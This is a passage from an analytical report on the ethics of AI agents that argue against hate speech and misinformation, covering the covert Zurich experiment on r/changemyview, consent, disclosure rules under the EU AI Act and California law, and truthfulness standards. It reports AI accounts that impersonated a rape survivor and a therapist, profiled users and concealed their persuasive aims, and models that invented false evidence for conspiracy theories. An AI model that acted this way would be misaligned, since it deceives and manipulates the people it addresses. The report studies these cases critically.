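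The randomised comparison between the AI methods is better evidence, and it offers little support for profiling. To personalise comments, the researchers inferred people's ethnicity and politics without permission. Personalised comments beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, but the margin of error was about eight points, so the researchers could not distinguish the benefit from zero.

### The researchers' defence

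The researchers argued that the topic had "high societal importance", that the experiment did little harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

Covert AI persuasion is an important subject, but a study of it is valuable only if its design can answer the question. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". OpenAI had studied the subject another way, by testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, as the moderators point out in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. An offline test can't show how people react in a live argument, so the experiment might have added something. But Trott objects that the researchers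 only asserted its importance and never weighed specific benefits against specific harms.

The claim of low risk is weaker. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, defines a low-risk study as one that exposes people only to the risks of daily life. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was not low-risk, although she might not have foreseen this as a committee member. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harm, but their registered plan allowed them to review comments shortly after posting them. Reviewers also learn little from a comment about the state of the person who receives it. One account posted a story of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men, where real survivors were likely to be reading.

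Trott adds that researchers who consider AI persuasion dangerous can't assume that their own use of it is harmless. This goes slightly too far, because something can be dangerous at scale and almost harmless in a single instance. But the experiment harmed the whole forum, because members come to argue with other people and all of them now have a reason to doubt that they are doing so. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argues in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the experiment also wronged other researchers, who depend on public trust, and the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated.

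The argument about disclosure has some force, since labelling every comment would have prevented any test of unlabelled ones. But participants can consent to a study without knowing exactly what it conceals. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants consented first and learned only after the conversation that their partner had been a language model. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked with an AI that followed a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed in a full debriefing afterward.

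The same approach to consent works outside the laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot in daily life. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but they did not know the chatbot's purpose. The covert persuasion moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

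This does not fully answer the Zurich researchers, because Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were using a chatbot, while the Reddit users thought they were arguing with people. Volunteers may also be more guarded than people who suspect nothing. Some questions about covert AI in human communities may be impossible to study realistically with everyone's consent, but that alone does not justify studying them without it.

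The argument about disclosure also does not explain why the researchers did not ask the moderators, who could have kept the study secret. Hurst compares the forum to a school, where researchers need the administration's permission before they approach the pupils. The r/changemyview moderators, who had helped with other studies, said they would have declined this one, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

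### The trial on X

Before the Zurich researchers used accounts that passed as ordinary users, Munger had done so on Twitter, Bilewicz and colleagues on Reddit, and Bär and colleagues in their 2024 trial on X. Bär's team relied on the platform's terms for consent and debriefed people afterwards.

| | r/changemyview | Trial on X | Standard DebunkBot experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being answered | Users asked for it | Users had posted in public | Agreed |
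| Being answered by a machine | No, and the forum banned it | No | Agreed |
| Being profiled for the reply | No | Did not arise, as the AI worked from the post | Participants supplied their own reasons |
| Being a research subject | No | Only through the platform's terms | Agreed |

Terms of service are a weak basis for consent under the Belmont standard. Even users who read them do not learn that a particular team may send them an AI-written rebuke and count their hateful posts for two weeks. The terms can at most establish that the platform permits the research.

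The trial on X was still easier to defend than the Reddit experiment. Each person got one reply, in a place where strangers often answer each other, and the AI did not invent a traumatic past or study the person's history. People could also opt out after the debriefing, which Hurst considers essential when researchers have not obtained consent. The Reddit users, however, had asked people to argue with them, so in that respect they had agreed to more.

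Opting out afterwards lets people withdraw their data but does not undo the contact. A debriefing can correct false beliefs if people are still there to receive it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. Researchers on a public forum cannot do this for bystanders, who may have read an invented story and moved on.

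A charity or company that runs an agent outside a university may not need approval from an ethics committee. But if it randomly assigns users different replies to see which works better, it is experimenting on them too.

### Does posting in public invite any reply?

Counter-speech would be impossible if people who attacked others had to agree to be contradicted. Anyone who makes a claim in public can expect others to contest it there, so a reply needs no permission. This justifies answering the claim, but not searching a hundred old posts for clues to the author's politics or experimenting on their behaviour. Whether it justifies an answer from a machine depends largely on what people expect in that forum and on whether the machine is labelled as one.

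Suppose a man posts that refugees are parasites and an agent replies once. He gets a notification and perhaps feels some embarrassment, while the people he insulted and other readers have an interest in seeing an answer. This argument for replying fails if the classifier was wrong. Chung and colleagues warn that an innocent speaker may then be publicly shamed, and they suggest that the tone of a reply could reflect the model's confidence. When confidence is low, the agent might ask what the person meant, and a deployer who finds a mistake should delete the reply and apologise.

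Suppose the agent replies to the same man ten times in a week. Each reply might be acceptable by itself, but together they amount to pursuit. Ten neighbours who each object once decide separately to speak, whereas a deployer controls all ten replies and can see how they add up. The software won't get tired, as the man will, and if he blocks one account, a deployer with thirty can continue from another.

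If someone has written ten hateful posts, his readers may need ten answers, but the deployer can post those answers without tagging or notifying him. There is also little evidence that answering him repeatedly would change his mind. The main field experiments with replies on Twitter and X sent each person only one message. In Velez and colleagues' study, the third of participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third. Their views moved no further, though both averages were low.

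The hardest cases involve people who are grieving or unwell. A father whose daughter has just died might post that a vaccine killed her. The claim may be false, and others may believe it, but a prompt correction from a stranger's software would be cruel. Someone in a psychotic episode might publicly accuse his neighbours of spying on him, yet he may be unable to treat a reply as an argument. In the father's case, the public has an interest in the facts about vaccines, but a deployer can publish them elsewhere without addressing him.

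An agent has to recognise such people to spare them, which seems to require profiling they never agreed to. The charities in Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups also wanted to know about a post's author before choosing a response. The deployer's purpose matters. Reading a few recent posts to decide whether to leave someone alone serves that person's interests, but using the same posts to find the argument they are least able to resist does not. A deployer can separate the two uses by keeping personal information away from the component that writes the reply. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a generator whose inputs are separate from user profiles. If the screening software detects signs of bereavement or illness, it should cancel the reply or pass the case to a human, and store nothing about the person's health.

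### What a deployer would owe

A deployer should follow the rules of the community it enters and ask the moderators first when the rules are unclear. A forum that exists to spread hate will refuse, but the deployer should still respect its rules, because the forum's members rely on them too and a deployer who ignores rules whenever it disapproves of a community isn't committed to following them. The deployer could instead ask the platform, which has authority over the forum's moderators, or answer the forum's claims when they appear elsewhere.

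The deployer should also limit repeat contact. One unsolicited reply per person, with further messages only if the person answers, is a reasonable default because most of the evidence concerns single replies. Any waiting period before the agent contacts the same person about a new post will be somewhat arbitrary, but a month would prevent the pursuit described above. The limit has to cover all the deployer's accounts, or the deployer could get round it by switching between them.

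People need a way to make the agent stop. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* recommends letting both users and communities contest automated replies or opt out of them. A plain "stop" or a block should end contact from every account the deployer runs, without a last attempt at persuasion. The deployer would have to keep a list of those who opted out, but the list needs only their account identifiers, not the posts that prompted the replies.

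The most committed haters will probably be among the first to opt out of the agent's messages, so the deployer will lose direct contact with some of the people it most wants to reach. But opting out doesn't give them a right to stop the deployer from answering their public claims in front of other people.

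## Disclosure of the machine, its sponsor and its purpose

People can only tell an agent to stop if they know that an agent wrote to them and who runs it. A reply from an account that looks like an ordinary user's gives them neither fact.

### Four kinds of disclosure

If a charity called Refugee Aid runs an agent that answers a post claiming that refugees get more money than pensioners, the charity could disclose that a machine wrote the reply, that Refugee Aid runs the machine, that the reply is meant to persuade readers the claim is false, and what instructions the machine follows. It can disclose any of these without the others. In July 2025, for example, anyone could see that Grok was an AI belonging to xAI, but nothing in its name or badge showed that its standing instructions had just changed.

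Disclosing that an account is a machine matters because people decide how much time to give a conversation, and how open to be in it, partly by who they are talking to. Someone who argues with a stranger all evening may hope to change the stranger's mind, which is impossible if the stranger is a machine whose instructions fix its conclusion. Readers also count how many people object to a post, and undisclosed machines can inflate that count. The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview gave every member a reason to doubt that they were arguing with people. A label matters less when the reply is just an official figure and a link, since the figure is the same whoever posts it.

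Knowing the sponsor helps readers judge its interests and gives them somebody to complain to. The same correction about refugee benefits carries different weight coming from a charity, the ministry that sets the benefits or a foreign government. An AI label alone can hide the sponsor's interests by making the reply seem to come from a neutral machine. The main objection to naming the sponsor is that people who oppose organised hate attract threats, though a charity can name itself without naming its staff. Dissidents under an authoritarian government may have to stay anonymous altogether, but they can still disclose that their agent is automated and what it is for. Readers can then take the missing name into account.

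A person can know that the agent is a machine and who sponsors it, and still misunderstand the conversation. The lonely nineteen-year-old may think that the agent wants to talk to him when its deployer is writing for other readers. For him to know what to expect, the statement of purpose has to be specific, such as "persuading readers that this claim is false" rather than "promoting healthy conversation," which would fit almost any agent.

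Agents with the same purpose can also follow very different instructions. One may have to concede a point when it is wrong, while another may be told never to concede and to hide that it is trying to persuade anyone. But publishing every instruction would help experienced posters of hate speech evade the detector or bait the agent into an embarrassing reply. A deployer could publish the instructions for what the agent tells people and withhold those for finding posts.

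These disclosures have to fit into a short reply. A notice such as "Automated reply from Refugee Aid. Aim: to persuade readers that this claim is false. Instructions in profile." takes up 109 characters. The Polish agent that answered posts about Ukrainian refugees was limited to 200 characters for its entire message.

### Munger's objection and the publicity test

Disclosure might make counter-speech useless. In Munger's experiment, a rebuke for using a racist slur had a clear effect only when it seemed to come from a white man with hundreds of followers. Quartz's *Racist tweeters can be convinced to stop spreading hate* reports that he did not consider bots a scalable answer to abuse on Twitter. "If people knew bots were tweeting at them, it would not work," he said.

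This was a prediction, because Munger never tested a labelled account. He also logged in and sent every message himself, so the accounts hid a false identity more than any automation.

If he was right, his method fails what philosophers call the publicity test. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its principle stays secret. He reasoned that if announcing a plan would turn everybody against it, the plan must threaten everybody with an injustice.

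*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives a looser version, which requires only that a government be able and willing to defend its policy in public. Unannounced restaurant inspections pass this version because everyone knows they happen, even though no cook knows the day. A charity might claim the same for thirty unlabelled accounts if it described the programme on its website. But restaurant owners accept inspections when they apply for a licence, and the people a bot answers have accepted nothing similar. Announcing the programme without labelling the accounts would also cast suspicion on every real person who objects to hate. The stricter version therefore suits an agent better, because it requires the agent's method to work on someone who knows about it at the time.

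Even so, the strict version rules out too much. Suppose a Muslim charity's agent answers a false claim about crime with accurate figures, and the man who made the claim dismisses them once he sees who sent them. The reply loses its influence because of his prejudice, although the charity did nothing wrong. Munger's rebukes, by contrast, depended on a sender who did not exist. The test should rule out a reply only if the influence lost through disclosure rested on a false belief that the deployer had created. Passing the test does not prove that a plan is just, because, as Kant pointed out, someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans.

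Munger was probably right about rebukes like his. They tell a man that somebody he might respect disapproves of him, and a bot label shows him that there is no such person. A label does less to weaken the arguments of an agent that relies on evidence.

### Experiments with AI labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

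Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. At the low end of that interval, the label reduced the effect by about 18%. Almost 95% of the people who saw the label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why it made so little difference.

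Posing as a human expert might still bring a small advantage. The AI label did 1.0 point worse than the human label, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). Among participants who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points (p = 0.063). Older participants also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. However, the experiment's AI label, "expert AI model", was flattering, and "automated account" might do less well.

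Disclosure also seems to make little difference in conversations. In the experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, an AI had a similar effect on conspiracy beliefs whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert. A deployer whose agent argues from evidence therefore has little to gain from hiding that it is a machine, at least once people are paying attention.

### An experiment with purpose and instructions

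*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a much fuller disclosure. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support again. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in an earlier study, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6, to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

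One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with added text, which said that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion and not to mention this aim, named the position it would defend, and said it would use facts and expert opinions. The card also quoted the first part of the instructions word for word. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt.

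| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (points) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | Participants who said they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 99% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% | 99% |

After adjusting for people's initial support, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The interval is narrow enough to be good evidence that the label made little difference. The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval, 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because each policy had only about eight participants per group and the statistical method pulls estimates from such small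 samples towards the overall average.

People who saw the fuller disclosure reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they sent slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). They also judged the campaign more harshly than the group that saw only the AI label. On seven-point scales, they rated its methods 0.34 points lower, and their support for penalising it was 0.35 points higher. Even then, the estimated rating of the campaign by someone who began undecided was slightly on the acceptable side of the scale's midpoint.

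An earlier result from *Just the Facts* seems to conflict with this one. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its effect, though the experiment could have missed a reduction of several points. But that warning mentioned no order to hide anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested purpose, method and concealment together, so they cannot tell which part people reacted to. Everyone knew that a campaign was behind the chat, so the purpose was hardly a secret, and the order to conceal it may have caused much of the damage. A deployer can avoid that damage by not giving such an order.

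### What the label result leaves open

Nearly everyone in the study already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Three in ten people in the unlabelled group remembered a label they had not seen. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge, their result does not show how a label would affect a reply in a feed, where readers may take the author for a person.

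Gallegos and colleagues came closer to that situation. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought that a human had written the message, 31% thought that an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many readers would therefore have learned something from a label, yet labeling the message barely changed its effect. But participants read the message as part of a survey, while someone scrolling through X can skip anything marked as automated. Suppose a label reduces the share of people who read a reply from 50% to 40% but does not change the effect on those who do. The total effect would fall by a fifth, and an experiment in which everybody reads the message could not detect this.

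Grok's replies, which clearly came from a machine, got fewer likes and answers than human replies in the same threads. This is only a hint that people ignore replies from machines, because the content of Grok's replies may be the reason. A test on a real platform would have to count everyone who saw a reply, including those who scrolled past.

### Was the lost half a cost?

The fuller disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's influence. A deployer could see this as a drawback of openness, or conclude that it never had a right to the influence it lost.

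How much a reader should infer from evidence depends on whether an advocate selected it. Suppose there are ten studies of a policy, of which seven are favourable if the policy works and three are if it doesn't. A reader who considers the two possibilities equally likely hears about three favourable studies. If the source picked them at random, the probability that all three would be favourable is 35 in 120 if the policy works and 1 in 120 if it doesn't, so the reader should become about 97% confident that it works. If the source was an advocate looking for three favourable studies, it would have found them either way, so the reader should stay at 50%.

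A reader who mistakes an advocate for a neutral source will be far too confident in what it says, and the deployer isn't entitled to that extra confidence. The chatbot in the experiment was an advocate because it was told to lead with the most compelling evidence for its assigned position. People who learned this had good reason to be less impressed. They also counterargued more, which suggests that some of them were thinking harder.

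Readers should discount the agent's message much less when the evidence can settle the question. If a post misstates the benefit rate and the agent links to the official one, the charity's motive hardly matters. If disclosure leads readers to dismiss the official rate because a campaign sent it, their mistake harms the refugees targeted by the post.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment cannot distinguish justified caution from excessive suspicion, because it measured opinions about policies and nobody knows how far those opinions should have moved. A better test would have the AI argue for both true and false claims, with and without a disclosure of its purpose. If disclosure made the false claims lose more persuasive power than the true ones, it would be improving people's judgement. If both lost the same amount, it would only be making people more suspicious.

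Even if disclosure makes counter-speech less effective, the deployer is not entitled to withhold it. A doctor has to mention a treatment's side effects even if some patients will then unwisely refuse it. The comparison is imperfect, because a patient who refuses treatment mainly harms himself, whereas someone who keeps spreading a falsehood harms other people. Protecting those people justifies contradicting him without his permission. But to justify deceiving him, the deployer would need good evidence that the deception protects them, and the effects in the field experiments are too small and uncertain to count as such evidence.

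The chatbot that revealed its purpose still had an effect of 6.3 points, which made it about as persuasive as the professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, who averaged 6.9. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different policies.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A charity that builds its own reply bot and runs it under its own name is the provider. If it buys a finished product, the seller has this duty.

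The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly cover AI bots on social networks. The duty to disclose applies even if the AI starts the interaction and there is only one exchange, so it seems to cover unsolicited replies. The exception for cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI applies only when almost no doubt remains. A notice in the terms of use is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant", and the system must disclose that it is an AI if someone asks. Simple rule-based responders are exempt, so the duty might not have applied to a scripted bot like Respond2Racism.

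According to the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. Article 50 does not contain this requirement, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court may read the law more narrowly. Article 50 also does not require anyone to reveal an agent's persuasive purpose or its instructions.

A separate rule protects bystanders, who read the exchange without taking part. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it. A public reply about refugees' benefits would normally require this disclosure, although a very short one that conveys no fact or opinion would not.

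Deployers do not have to label such text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including the facts, and not just the grammar. The European Commission also expects whoever takes responsibility to publish their identity and contact details, so readers can find out who is responsible for the text even if they are not told that a machine wrote it.

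Human review removes the duty of disclosure to the person in the conversation only if humans properly review the AI's replies, send them and act as the main partners in the exchange.

| How the charity works | Must the interlocutor learn that it is an AI? | Must the published text carry an AI label? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and posts replies alone | Yes | Yes |
| Staff check the substance, but the agent posts and continues the conversation | Probably | Not for the replies that staff have checked, if the charity takes editorial responsibility |
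| Staff check the drafts, send them and handle the answers themselves | No | No, on the same condition |
| People choose to chat privately with the agent on the charity's website | Yes | No, because the charity does not publish the text |

The Polish trial would be hard to place, because people reviewed every draft but the replies appeared on a bot account.

A volunteer who uses AI in a purely personal capacity has no deployer's duties under the Act, but if the volunteer acts under the charity's authority, the charity's duties cover that use. Systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research are exempt from Article 50, though data protection law and ethical standards still apply to them. A covert experiment on a forum might therefore be exempt from the disclosure rules that bind a charity. A charity that tests different replies partly to improve its campaign cannot use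 this exemption.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the amendment left both of these disclosure rules unchanged. But the amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. These marks are for software to detect and do not replace a notice that people can see.

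National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

### Political advertising in the EU

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closer to requiring disclosure of purpose. Since 10 October 2025, political advertisements have had to carry a label naming the sponsor and, where relevant, the election, referendum or law-making process they concern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the regulation as a model for persuasive AI, though it does not regulate chatbots.

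Most counter-speech falls outside this regulation. A message from a charity counts as political advertising only if it is likely and designed to influence a vote or a law-making process, so an ordinary reply to racist abuse does not qualify. Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, explains that the labelling rules do not apply to unpaid posts by civil society groups, even political ones. But if Refugee Aid paid an agency to run its agent during a referendum on asylum, the replies would probably need the label.

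The rules on targeting could affect even a charity that runs its own agent. Anyone who uses personal data to address a political advertisement to particular people online needs their explicit consent, and may not profile them by political or religious belief at all. Consent is required even if those people made the data public. An agent that searched X for opponents of asylum and answered them during a referendum campaign might break these rules. The charity could argue that a public answer is open to everyone and so targets nobody, but the definition of targeting does not clearly settle the point.

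Calabrese also describes how a law meant to make political purposes visible has unintentionally given some organisations a reason to disguise theirs. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, so even organisations willing to label theirs cannot run them on those platforms. Some have had to reword their messages, for instance from "support women's rights" to "celebrate women's rights".

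### California's bot law

California passed its bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. As passed, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Operators are not liable if they disclose clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot.

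Refugee Aid's agent could pose as a person in California without breaking this law, as long as it sold nothing and did not try to influence an election. An agent that campaigned for a candidate would break the law only if its operator also meant to deceive people about the content of its messages. The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person, so a charity whose staff approve each reply could argue that its account is not a bot. An operator that must disclose a bot does not have to disclose the bot's sponsor, purpose or instructions.

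## Honesty in an agent that argues for one side

Refugee Aid's agent could disclose its sponsor, purpose and instructions and still post the wrong benefit rate. Disclosure helps readers judge who is arguing with them, but it doesn't make the arguments accurate or fair.

### Truthfulness, honesty and candour

Truthfulness means saying only what is true, honesty means saying only what you believe, and candour means not hiding what matters. A woman who tells you a shop closes at six, because it did last week, is honest but not truthful if it now closes at five. If she tells you only the right closing time when she knows the shop has sold out of what you want, her answer is truthful and honest but not candid.

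Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, apply these ideas to software. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. They call a system "broadly truthful" if it also avoids misleading people with true statements and is open about the limits of its knowledge, which comes close to candour. Because no system is always right, they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. An agent would be negligent if it quoted last year's benefit rate after the ministry had published a new one, but not if it quoted the ministry's current figure and the ministry later corrected it.

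### Whose honesty?

A language model will assert or deny that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals, depending on its instructions, so it is hard to say which it believes, if either. But models can distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent. In experiments described below, 22.8% of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false when its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, and 5.9% were false when they required accuracy. It could therefore have avoided most of the false claims, so making them was negligent whether or not the model has beliefs.

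Evans and colleagues doubt that requiring the model to be honest would be enough. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes. Training that rewards both honesty and useful falsehoods could also produce a system that believes the falsehoods.

The deployer has beliefs but may never read the agent's replies. Evans and colleagues compare this to a spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, even though she has not. A charity director's sincere belief in the cause also doesn't make an invented statistic honest.

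It makes more sense to judge the procedure that produces the replies, including its instructions, its sources and how it chooses between drafts. Evans and colleagues take this approach when they define an AI "lie" as a falsehood selected to benefit the speaker with little or no selection for truth. One test of a claim is whether the agent would have said something different if the facts had been different. An agent that looks up the benefit rate and posts whatever it finds passes. One that writes sixteen drafts and posts the most persuasive fails unless another step removes false drafts, even if nobody means to deceive. The deployer chose the procedure and is therefore responsible for it.

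A deployer can't leave honesty to the company that made the model. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models must not lie or withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, but a business that builds on the model can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to hide that its bot "Fred" runs on GPT-4. If a user asks which model it uses, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people like this may break its usage policies. Models also depart from their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent discrepancies.

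### Five cases

The table applies the three standards to things an agent might do, and judges honesty by the procedure.

| What the agent does | Truthful? | Honest? | Candid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents first-person testimony | No | No | No |
| Makes a true but one-sided case | Yes | Yes | Only if the missing facts would not change the reader's conclusion |
| Makes a confident claim on a disputed question | Nobody knows | Only if the evidence it found justifies the confidence | No |
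| Supports a true conclusion with a false claim | No | Yes, if it made a real effort to check | Yes, if it did not know |
| Follows an instruction to hide that it is trying to persuade | Possibly | Until somebody asks | No |

The accounts on r/changemyview that posed as a rape survivor and a shelter worker clearly invented their testimony. Smaller inventions are easier to overlook. The researchers in the Polish trial told their agent to write as a Polish Twitter user, so a reply that began "As a Pole, I'm ashamed" would also have been false testimony. A deployer that wants a personal story can quote a real person who has agreed to it. Polite phrases such as "sorry to hear that" are harmless when the reply is labeled as machine-written.

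A one-sided case can mislead. Suppose a post says refugees get more than pensioners, who receive €900 a month, and the agent replies that refugees receive only €450. That is true, but the state also pays €500 of their rent, so the total is €950 and the post was right. The agent may leave out facts that don't affect the answer, but not the rent payment. A lawyer may present only one side in court because a trained opponent presents the other, but the person arguing with the agent in a comment thread may never have heard of the rent payment.

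Confidence persuades, so it is tempting to sound certain on disputed questions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded quiz-takers of both right and wrong answers more effectively than people with an incentive to persuade. An analysis of the wording suggested that this was partly because the model expressed more conviction. Evans and colleagues point out that a claim can be more than 50% likely to be true and still be unacceptable if the speaker sounds much surer than the evidence allows. An agent that answers a post about immigration and wages can write "most studies find a small effect" instead of "immigration doesn't lower wages". The hedged version is slightly longer and gives the other person less to attack.

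People often make false claims in support of true conclusions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people and language models argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When the assigned answer was correct, people still made false statements in 35% of conversations, and the models in 4.8%. Almost half of the models' cases came from one question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 correctly argued that it would be, but repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 mm instead of 0.04 mm. A reader who catches such an error may also reject the conclusion.

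An agent told to hide its persuasive goal, like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, can do so without saying anything false. But if someone asks whether it is trying to change their mind, answering "no" is a lie and refusing to answer is evasive. The deployer can avoid this by letting the agent answer "yes".

### What a truth constraint costs

A truth constraint is an instruction to an AI to use only accurate claims when persuading. Costello and colleagues measured how much this constraint reduces persuasiveness as part of four experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, with 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an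 AI arguing against a theory was usually arguing for the correct position.

In the second experiment, a standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence for whichever side it argued, but in the third it had to use accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Permission to invent evidence | Truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points) | 11.9 | 4.6 |
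| Fall in belief when the AI argued against it (points) | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Requiring the AI to be truthful reduced its influence by 1.9 points when it argued against the theories, a difference that chance could explain, and by 7.3 points when it argued for them. Being truthful therefore takes away most of a deployer's influence if its cause is false, but little if its cause is true. This also limits the damage when a well-meaning deployer is mistaken about its cause.

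The constraint weakened the case for the theories in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was told to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory by giving accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% of the earlier effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4.3 points of the 7.3-point reduction in the effect, and the conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory account for most of the rest.

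This comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomised experiment. Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately, participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers label its results exploratory. But the arguments against the theories worked almost as well on the new participants, so they were not simply harder to persuade. Given the margins of error, the constraint could still have reduced the truthful side's effect by up to about five points.

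A truth constraint also does not stop an agent from misleading people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI that promoted a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an AI could describe real secret government experiments and let the reader infer that aircraft trails are another. A better instruction would also forbid the agent from omitting context that would change the conclusion.

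Readers can't be relied on to resist a persuasive falsehood, especially if they are undecided. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI persuaders had an estimated advantage of only one percentage point when arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood to people who were 50% sure of their own answer. The advantage was 17 points with people who were 90% sure, mainly because those who were confident and right were hard to dissuade. The undecided readers whom many counter-speakers hope to reach are the easiest to mislead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also cites research by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade more than accurate ones.

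The choice of model matters too. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four of the most advanced models at the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theories when instructed to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers have since replaced all four models, so a deployer would have to test the current ones.

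### Does persuasion come at the expense of accuracy?

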